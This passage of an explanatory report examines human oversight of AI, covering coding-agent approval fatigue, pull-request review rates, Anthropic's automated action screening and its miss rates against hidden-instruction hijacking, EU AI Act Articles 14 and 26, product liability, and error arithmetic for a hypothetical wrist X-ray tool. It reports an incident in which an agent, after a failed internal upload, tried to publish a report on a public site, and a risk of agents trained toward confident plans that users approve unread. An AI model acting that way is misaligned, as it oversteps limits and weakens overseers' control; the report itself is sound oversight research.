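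Developers did most of their checking at the end, and they checked more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing the code was hard even for experts, because there was a lot of it and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Each correction could also change other parts, so they had to read it all again.

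Many users saved time by judging the work from the agent's plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming summaries for anything odd. These shortcuts are sensible, but they fail predictably when the agent departs from its plan or the code has a bug that nobody thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. One developer therefore argued that people could stop reading the code only if they took full responsibility for the tests.

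The developers trusted the agents most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This developer had done everything that an instruction to review the output could require, but did not know enough to recognise a subtle error.

### More code than reviewers can read

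Software companies usually have a second check. A developer submits a batch of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the company's code. This review can catch bad code, but it comes too late to stop a command that wipes a database.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests, based on the company's own labels.

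Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Each reviewer kept up roughly the same amount of careful review, but the amount of code grew. The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

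The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen sharply if human review had been stopping a lot of bad code. After an AI-written pull request, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there. Perhaps the AI's code was good enough, or automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught. Developers may also have checked the agent's work before submitting it.

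The result counts against the simple view that less human review quickly leads to collapse, but it doesn't show that the lost review was worthless. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices it is bad, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company they studied also had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so one would expect AI to do well there.

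### Whether agents weaken their overseers

The reviewers at that company ran out of time. A more worrying possibility is that working with agents makes people worse at judging them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can test an agent in every situation it may meet, so somebody has to supervise it in use. That person must follow a long plan, understand a stream of technical detail and foresee consequences while trying to get their own work done. Repeated prompts tire them, and having the agent do the work erodes their skill and awareness, as Bainbridge had argued of plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues think that current products make this worse because developers judge the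 products by speed and completed tasks, and leave users to work out how to supervise.

Training agents on user approvals could also create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent can present a plan in three confident lines or in a page that mentions two risks, and a tired user approves the short version but questions the long one. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains the model on it, later models will produce more short, confident plans, and users will have even less reason to stop and think.

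The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. The testers' falling rate of refusals supports fatigue within a session, subject to the reservation about fast clickers. Long-term loss of skill is less certain. The colonoscopy studies of deskilling disagree with one another. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other AI uses, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their evidence about coding agents comes partly from the Microsoft interview study, which Passi co-wrote. The evidence does not include a study that plants errors in code and tests the same developers before and after a year with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential risk, and it is a plausible warning about how developers might train models.

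They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The difference is real, but users are already adapting, by approving actions automatically and interrupting the agent more often. Nobody has shown whether this makes them better or worse at preventing harm.

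### What could replace constant approval

A product could ask for approval only when a step can't be reversed. Claude Code's newer settings already let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can restore earlier versions from their code's history. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its programming interface appear irreversible. If the same share applied to the user with 200 prompts a day, 16 prompts would remain every ten days. If the one harmful command were among them, one prompt in 16 would be harmful, often enough to make the prompts worth reading.

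The drawback is that the system has to recognise an irreversible step beforehand, and if it misses one, the user gets no prompt. The 0.8 per cent figure is itself an AI model's estimate. Some reversible actions also do lasting damage. A developer can correct a wrong price on a shop's website, but some customers may already have paid it.

Users can also choose which actions to review based on the type of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story, describes an engineer who runs three or four agents at once without approval prompts for his own code, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

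Limits set in advance protect even a user who isn't paying attention. A sandbox, for example, restricts the agent to certain files and services. In the hierarchy of controls it is a protective device, so it ranks above any control that depends on the user clicking to approve. It also makes the agent less useful. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that require network access break the isolation. A programmer who needs the agent to download a package may turn the sandbox off.

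In automated screening, another AI model decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's version reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. A quick filter flags suspicious commands, and a slower check reconsiders them. In the company's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, which would be less than one wrong block a day for the user with 200 prompts.

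The screening system missed 17 per cent of the 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Asking the user would settle whether they had agreed, which a screening model can only infer.

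However, a person clicking through the remaining prompts would add little. In the experiment with planted commands, screening missed 116, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Anthropic also promotes screening as a way to leave agents running for hours, so nobody may be watching when a dangerous action gets through. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

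In an independent test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack its agents through hidden instructions failed with screening on. But on average only 0.09 per cent of attempts had succeeded against its latest models without screening, so there was very little room for screening to improve the result. In a harder trial by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the screening system missed 12 per cent of attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7 per cent afterwards.

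Better summaries would give users fewer and larger things to judge. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. This has some promise, because people seem to review plans more critically than single commands. But changes shown at the end have already happened, and a plan shown at the start cannot include what the agent improvises later. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan would have mentioned only the internal drive. A summary is also the agent's own account of its work, so a person or another system has to compare it with the record of what the agent did.

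The last remedy is to treat oversight as a job that needs proper design. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade badly.

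In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried such changes over three months with eight university tutors. The tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, which is closer to checking an agent's finished work than to approving its commands. They found the work repetitive and isolating. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made it more interesting, and a way to share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, which was reasonable because the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. The study was small and didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it can't establish whether the changes made the assistant safer.

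Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward volume. All of these take up working time, which companies buy coding agents to save. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews and planting errors to see who catches them, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff, and a developer who knows that the company times reviews can leave the code open without reading it.

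## The law: Article 14 of the EU AI Act and product safety rules

Companies that make or use coding agents can largely decide how people oversee these agents, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally. Laws on product safety and liability rarely mention overseers, but they do take account of the foreseeable use of a product. For most AI products in the home, these laws matter more than the AI Act.

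### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's wording as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "Effectively" sets a demanding standard, and an alert as late as the one in Uber's test car in Tempe would not meet it.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a provider can't assume an ideal user. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This fits the hierarchy of controls, as does Article 9 on risk management, which puts safe design before information and training.

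Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of an AI system for reading scans might build in an alarm for unusual results and tell hospitals how many scans one doctor should read in a day. Paragraph 3 does not rank the two kinds of measure, although the instruction, unlike the alarm, works only in hospitals that follow it.

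Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

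The list covers most of what an overseer needs, including knowledge of the system and a means of control, but it omits time and a reason to stay alert. An overseer with 15 seconds per case could have all five abilities and still miss most errors, so a provider who does only what the list requires may fail the general standard in paragraph 1.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 40 of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, only 16 will be accepted by both. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, the number could be close to 40.

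EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative.

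If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

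Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time per decision, although workload strongly affects how well people check an AI system's output. The "necessary support" that the article requires for overseers could reasonably include enough time, but a court or regulator would have to interpret it that way.

The Act also imposes a general AI literacy duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, including coding agents. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission had wanted to remove the direct obligation, but the European Parliament insisted on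 keeping it in this softer form.

### When the duties start

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and biometrics
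- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I.

The first group had been due to comply by 2 August 2026. The European Union said it delayed this deadline because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed to start counting down to the new deadline only once the standards and other tools were available. Cuatrecasas explains that the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but may have to meet them without finished standards.

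Many products will be exempt for longer, because a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029, with neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Other systems have no final deadline, and a provider may hesitate to make a safety improvement large enough to bring the whole product under the Act.

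### How the duty divides for a hiring tool

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a tool that chooses which job applicants to interview. Its provider states that the tool should select people from every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool has missed its provider's target.

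If a hiring tool selects applicants from one group less often than those from another, Article 14 requires the provider to make the problem visible and give the employer a way to correct it. The tool could show the selection rate for each group, raise an alert when one group's rate falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's, and let a recruiter reinstate rejected applicants. The provider would also have to explain the tool's limits and the risk of relying on it too much.

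The employer, as the deployer, has to choose a recruiter who understands the alert and has the authority to reject the shortlist. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If the recruiter has 200 applications to check before lunch, only the employer can change that, but the provider has to fix the tool if it hides the rejected applications.

The alert does not show whether the tool was unfair. One more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. If the tool had picked 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, chance would be a very poor explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's 80 per cent threshold does not bind the recruiter, who must consider EU discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. A shortlist could therefore meet the provider's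 threshold and still be unlawful.

### Which products escape Article 14

Most of the products in the earlier cases fall outside Article 14 or come under it only indirectly.

| Product | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Yes, from December 2027 | Employment is a listed area |
| AI that scores mammograms | Yes, from August 2028 | It is a medical device that an outside body must assess |
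| Tesla Autopilot | Not directly | Vehicles have their own approval rules |
| Robot lawnmower | Not directly | Machinery has its own safety rules |
| General-purpose chatbot | Usually not | Its provider does not intend it for a listed or medical use |
| Coding agent | Usually not | Programming is not a listed area |
| Talking toy or smart oven | Sometimes | It depends on what the AI does and how the product is assessed |

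For cars, the EU intends to add corresponding requirements to its vehicle rules later. The Omnibus moved machinery to the same arrangement. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so a robot lawnmower whose AI keeps it away from people should eventually face similar requirements. The Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, for other products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well.

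AI in a toy or household product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" or is itself the regulated product. The product must also be of a kind that requires assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus redefined a safety component as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under its introductory text, AI intended solely for convenience or user assistance does not have a safety function.

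Suppose an oven's AI decides when to stop heating, and the manufacturer sells this as a convenience. If the AI fails and the oven overheats, someone could be hurt, so the feature seems to meet the second half of the definition whatever the manufacturer calls it. A manufacturer will probably rely on the introductory text to argue otherwise. The classification of such products will be uncertain until a court or the Commission settles the point.

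Article 26 does little for people who use a product at home, even if the product is high-risk. Its duties fall on deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Nobody at home therefore has to assign a competent overseer, train them or keep the logs.

Providers of systems in the Annex III areas can also conclude that their own product is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that flags when a teacher's marks differ from their usual pattern is an example. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still over-rely on a system meant only to support them. If a head teacher sees the flag and changes the marks without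 rereading the work, the flag has in effect determined the marks. Article 14 requires no protection against this, because the provider has classed the software as not high-risk.

The provider makes this assessment itself, and no authority has to approve it before the product goes on sale. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still document its reasoning and register the product, and authorities can demand to see the assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in the documented assessment. This modest change would at least make providers explain why they expect the human review to be real.

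### Is it enough to "remain aware"?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of it, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier begin their criticism with the causes of automation bias, which psychologists say include tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and whether people expect to answer for the result. Awareness of the bias does not remove most of these causes. For example, a recruiter who has read about it is no less tired. Even so, a provider might treat the duty as a requirement to notify, and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

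Awareness may still be useful, and Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether it is an adequate remedy. But in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled even doctors trained to question AI, which suggests that awareness alone is not enough.

Article 14 puts the duty about automation bias on providers, who control the design and the instructions. Deployers control workload, staffing and the working environment, so they have the most influence over whether people have time to check the system's output. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias and therefore gives them no explicit duty to deal with it.

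Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. To show a pattern, an investigator needs many decisions and has to know which were wrong, which is itself open to dispute in the hiring example. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. Logs showing that someone approved 80 applications in ten minutes would be fairly good evidence. But if a rejected applicant complains after seven months, a deployer that kept its logs for the minimum six may no longer have them.

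Parts of this have good answers. A provider who only adds a warning may not have complied, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier take this view themselves, and argue that Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They also consider it plausible that Article 26's references to competence, training and support oblige deployers to address the bias where deployers control its causes. No court has ruled on this yet, but if courts agree, the duty will be much stronger than the phrase "remain aware" suggests.

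The mild wording may also reflect unsettled science. Explanations and first opinions, for example, both looked promising before experiments gave disappointing results. If the Act had required either in 2024, companies might now be legally obliged to use a measure that doesn't work. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence. They regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

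A stricter duty could also lead people to rely on AI too little. A provider worried about liability might design its product to cast doubt on every answer, and overseers would then reject good advice. The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which Laux and Ruschemeier interpret as a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. That preference is easier to defend for a hiring tool than for a cancer scan, where a patient may die if a doctor dismisses a correct warning. A standard that covers both over-reliance and under-reliance would be safer.

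### Does mandatory oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests they can't. If so, he says, requiring oversight is harmful as well as ineffective. It gives agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability by blaming that person when something goes wrong.

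Green's premise about the evidence holds for many of the oversight arrangements people use, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the MASAI trial, radiologists and AI together did at least as well as two radiologists. The premise is a much better fit for a tired user clicking through a coding agent's prompts. Green's conclusion therefore applies to an oversight arrangement that does not work, and a company can measure whether a particular arrangement works.

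The AI Act also partly answers the second step, because it requires oversight in addition to accuracy, risk management and data quality. A provider therefore cannot lawfully rely on an overseer to make up for a bad system. Enforcement is the weak point, because a regulator may find it easier to confirm that an overseer exists than to judge whether the system is good enough. Green's objection is strongest against the exception for systems whose output gets "proper human review". Expecting a person to review the output helps exempt the product from the high-risk rules, including the requirement to make that person's oversight effective.

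A decision that is only nominally human can still count as automated under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even though the lender had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

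Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This suits a government department choosing software for welfare claims. It is harder to apply to a toy or an oven, since no public body decides whether a family should buy one. For consumer products, the nearest equivalent is to require the manufacturer to show before sale that the product is safe with the people who will actually use it. Product safety law already does this in part.

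### Product safety law and the inattentive user

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where more specific rules do not. A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Assessors must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, which groups will use it (children in particular), and any functions that learn or change.

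The test depends on how people use the product, regardless of the instructions in the manual. If a company uses the manual to tell parents to supervise every conversation with a talking toy, it still has to consider that many parents will be in another room. Unlike Article 14, the regulation does not list the abilities an overseer needs, but it applies now and covers products whose AI nobody would class as high-risk.

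The Machinery Regulation, which will replace the current machinery directive in January 2027, more explicitly requires manufacturers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and to reduce risks in the order set by the hierarchy of controls. For a robot lawnmower, a blade that stops when the machine is lifted ranks above a warning to keep children off the grass. A manufacturer that relied on the owner to watch the mower the whole time it was running would have to explain why it could not reduce the risk further through design.

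### Who pays after an accident

Safety rules apply before and during a product's sale, while liability law determines who pays once someone has been hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products put on the market after that date. Injured people generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a manufacturer, so if a country is late, its courts will go on applying national law based on the 1985 directive.

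A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The directive's introductory text says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user's foreseeable lack of concentration. It also says that a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. This undermines the defence that the manual told the user to pay attention at all times, although a court could still find that a particular user was too reckless for their conduct to count as foreseeable use.

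The directive also keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's conduct, such as an overseer's, together cause an injury. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its one-third share of the compensation. In a comparable case under the directive, if the court found the car defective, the victims could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which might then seek a contribution from the driver. An injured driver would be in a weaker position, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the claimant's own fault contributed to the injury.

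This protects bystanders well, but it does not cover every failure of oversight. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that is not used professionally. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would have to rely on discrimination law, and a company whose coding agent deletes a business database would probably have to rely on its contract. Chatbots are a harder case because they are software, and therefore products, but the directive does not treat information itself as a product. Someone harmed by wrong medical advice would probably have to argue that the software was defective, and the manufacturer might reply that the complaint is about the information it gave.

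### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product safety rules but contains few detailed requirements itself. It defines a product as a tangible item, so the rules can cover AI only as part of a physical product. A teddy bear with a chatbot inside is covered, but the same chatbot on a parent's phone is not.

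In March 2026 the UK government began consulting on a new core framework for product safety. The Department for Business and Trade's *Product regulation* describes the existing framework, based on the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, as in need of an upgrade. Its proposals cover basic requirements, accountability throughout the supply chain, product information and enforcement. The department wants everyone in the supply chain to take proactive steps to protect consumers. This could matter for AI toys, where the company that trained the model, the toymaker and the shop may each assume somebody else has checked what the toy says. A companion consultation deals with market surveillance and enforcement.

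Until new regulations replace them, the 2005 rules set the general test in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's regulation. The British test also depends on normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and takes into account risks to children and the effect of warnings and instructions. Liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 depends partly on what people might reasonably be expected to do with a product. A British regulator could therefore already decide that a smart oven is unsafe because its owner will predictably be asleep when the warning arrives. The 2005 rules do not set out how the regulator should find out what owners will do, and they were written when few household products could act without someone in front of them.

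## How to assess a product together with its user

A manufacturer can test the product and its user together to find out what users will do. Patients and customers are affected by how often the user and the AI together reach the wrong answer, which can differ a lot from how often the AI alone is wrong.

An invented medical device can show how such an assessment works. A company sells software called the "wrist reader" to minor injury units, where nurses treat cuts, sprains and simple fractures. The software examines an X-ray of an injured wrist, reports "fracture" or "no fracture", and draws a box around any break it finds. The nurse looks at the X-ray, examines the wrist, and either fits a splint or sends the patient home. A hospital radiologist reads every X-ray the next working day. The software is wrong about 4 X-rays in 100, and the company's safety case relies on the nurse to catch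 its mistakes.

### Describe the users and their job

The company starts by writing down who will use the software and where. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends this in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The FDA asks about the users' training, the setting and the workflow, and suggests considering what else users might be doing at the same time. The company has to allow for an agency nurse on a first night shift with eleven people waiting, as well as the experienced nurse in a quiet room it may have pictured. The company intends the software for adults only.

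It then lists what the nurse must notice, decide and do, and how long the nurse has.

| Problem | What the nurse must notice | What to decide and do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses a fracture | A break with no box around it, or a tender bone | Overrule the AI and fit a splint | About four minutes |
| AI marks healthy bone | That the line in the box is normal | Overrule the AI and treat a sprain | About four minutes |
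| Software shows another patient's X-ray | The wrong name or the wrong hand | Stop, reload and report the fault | Before treatment |
| AI becomes less accurate | More disagreements than usual | Report it and stop using the AI | Days or weeks |

A nurse who works two shifts a week has little chance of noticing the last problem, so the company must give the job of spotting it to someone who can see the figures for many patients. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this kind of exercise, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. For each layer of oversight, the template records which signals people monitor and how often, how they assess the risk, and what they can do about it.

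The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. Finding a fracture that the AI has missed is probably critical, because a patient who goes home with an untreated break can lose some use of the hand.

### List the use errors and foreseeable misuse

A practical guide that Mathias, Schmitt and colleagues published in NEJM AI, which TU Dresden (2026) announced in March, is useful for this step. *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, from EKFZ for Digital Health, the research centre behind the guide, describes the guide's seven risks. The examples and checks below apply them to the wrist reader.

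| Risk | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A nurse takes "no fracture" to mean "no injury", but the software checks only bones | Ask nurses to explain the output |
| Miscalibrated trust | Nurses rely on the AI as much for blurred X-rays as for sharp ones | Compare acceptance of wrong outputs on both |
| Automation bias | A nurse feels a tender bone but sends the patient home because there is no box | Plant missing boxes |
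| Deskilling | After a year, nurses find fewer fractures when the software is down | Test the same nurses without AI each year |
| Technostress | Extra logins and alerts wear nurses out | Observe shifts and ask staff |
| Indication creep | A unit uses the software on children | Record patients' ages |
| Changes and operating modes | An update alters the sensitivity setting and nobody tells the nurses | Ask nurses which setting is on |

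Mathias and colleagues drew on existing standards, regulatory guidance, research and discussions with experts. They have not yet tested their recommendations on real devices, so the list is better used as a prompt than as proof that nothing is missing. A company should add workload to the list, because tiredness and interruptions can make any of the seven worse. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for manufacturers from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), adds "verification fatigue", when people tire of checking, and disruption to the way staff work.

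### What the reviewer adds

The company needs to know how many errors the nurse removes and how many the nurse adds. Three quantities determine the result:

- e, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- m, the chance that the nurse accepts a wrong output
- r, the chance that the nurse replaces a right output with a wrong one.

The final error rate is e·m + (1 − e)·r.

If the AI reads 10,000 X-rays with an error rate e of 4 per cent, it gets 400 wrong and 9,600 right. If the nurses accept 10 per cent of the wrong outputs, 40 errors get through. If they also wrongly change 1 per cent of the right ones, they add 96 errors. The total is 136, or 1.36 per cent, and the nurses introduced most of them.

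| AI error rate (e) | Wrong outputs accepted (m) | Right outputs spoiled (r) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 1% | 1.36% |
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 2.96% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.49% |

In the last row, the nurses correct 50 errors in 10,000 X-rays but introduce 99, so the error rate is higher than the 1 per cent it would be without them. A reviewer reduces errors only if e·(1 − m) is greater than (1 − e)·r. If m is 50 per cent and r is 1 per cent, this is true only when the AI is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reduced errors in one version of a product may therefore increase them once the AI improves.

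High values of m are realistic. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that moderately experienced readers in the planted-error mammogram experiment were right only 24.8 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If the nurses did equally badly, m would be about 75 per cent and the final error rate about 3.97 per cent, so having a person check every X-ray would bring the company almost no benefit.

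The formula assumes that every error does equal harm, which is rarely true. Suppose the only mistakes made by the AI with the 1 per cent error rate are missed fractures. In 1,000 X-rays it misses 10. The nurses find 5 of these but also put splints on about 10 healthy wrists, so the number of errors rises from 10 to about 15. If a missed fracture is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary splint, patients are still better off with the nurses. The company should therefore calculate the two kinds of error separately and decide how to weight them before it sees the results.

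The formula also assumes that a nurse who rejects a wrong output reaches the right answer. This is true when there are only two possible answers. A doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one, and the formula would then understate the errors.

### Better than whom?

The formula compares the nurse and AI together with the AI alone. A hospital may care more about whether the pair does better than a nurse without AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Wilson and colleagues cite, found that on average human-AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone.

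The wrist reader could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose nurses are wrong 8 per cent of the time without the AI, and accept 80 per cent of its wrong outputs when they use it. With e at 4 per cent and r at 1 per cent, the nurses and AI together are wrong 4.16 per cent of the time, which is about half the nurses' own error rate but slightly higher than the AI's. If the nurses accepted only half of the wrong outputs, the pair would be wrong less often than either alone.

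The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with current models. But the later trial of Everett's system fits the same pattern. MASAI cannot test this pattern because it had no AI-only group. An average over many tasks doesn't show whether a particular pair will do well, so the company still has to measure its own m and r.

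Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and overrides them. Synergy, the most demanding standard, requires the person and AI together to outperform either alone. The wrist reader's safety case depends on error detection. The company does not need to prove synergy, but advertising "better than either alone" based only on a comparison with unaided nurses would be misleading.

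### Plant errors and count

Before testing, the company sets a target, say a final error rate of no more than 2 per cent. If r is 1 per cent, the nurses' own errors account for 0.96 points of this, so the AI's errors may contribute at most 1.04 points. To meet the target, nurses can accept no more than 26 per cent of the wrong outputs. FDA's draft guidance recommends setting the test plan and analysis beforehand, because a company that chooses its measure afterwards can usually find one that looks good.

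The company recruits nurses from several units and has them read X-rays under ordinary time pressure, with interruptions. Most of the AI's outputs are correct, and the session starts with a run of correct ones so that the nurses can start to trust it. The seeded errors include missing boxes as well as false ones. Where possible, the company uses mistakes the AI made during development, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The company also counts how often nurses overturn correct outputs, and has a second group read the same X-rays without AI.

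The assessment must include the hard cases. The FDA's draft warns that software which rejects "low quality" images can look more accurate because it has discarded the difficult ones. If the software that reads wrist X-rays refuses 5 per cent of them, nurses have to read those without help, and the company should include their results in the total.

### How many errors to plant

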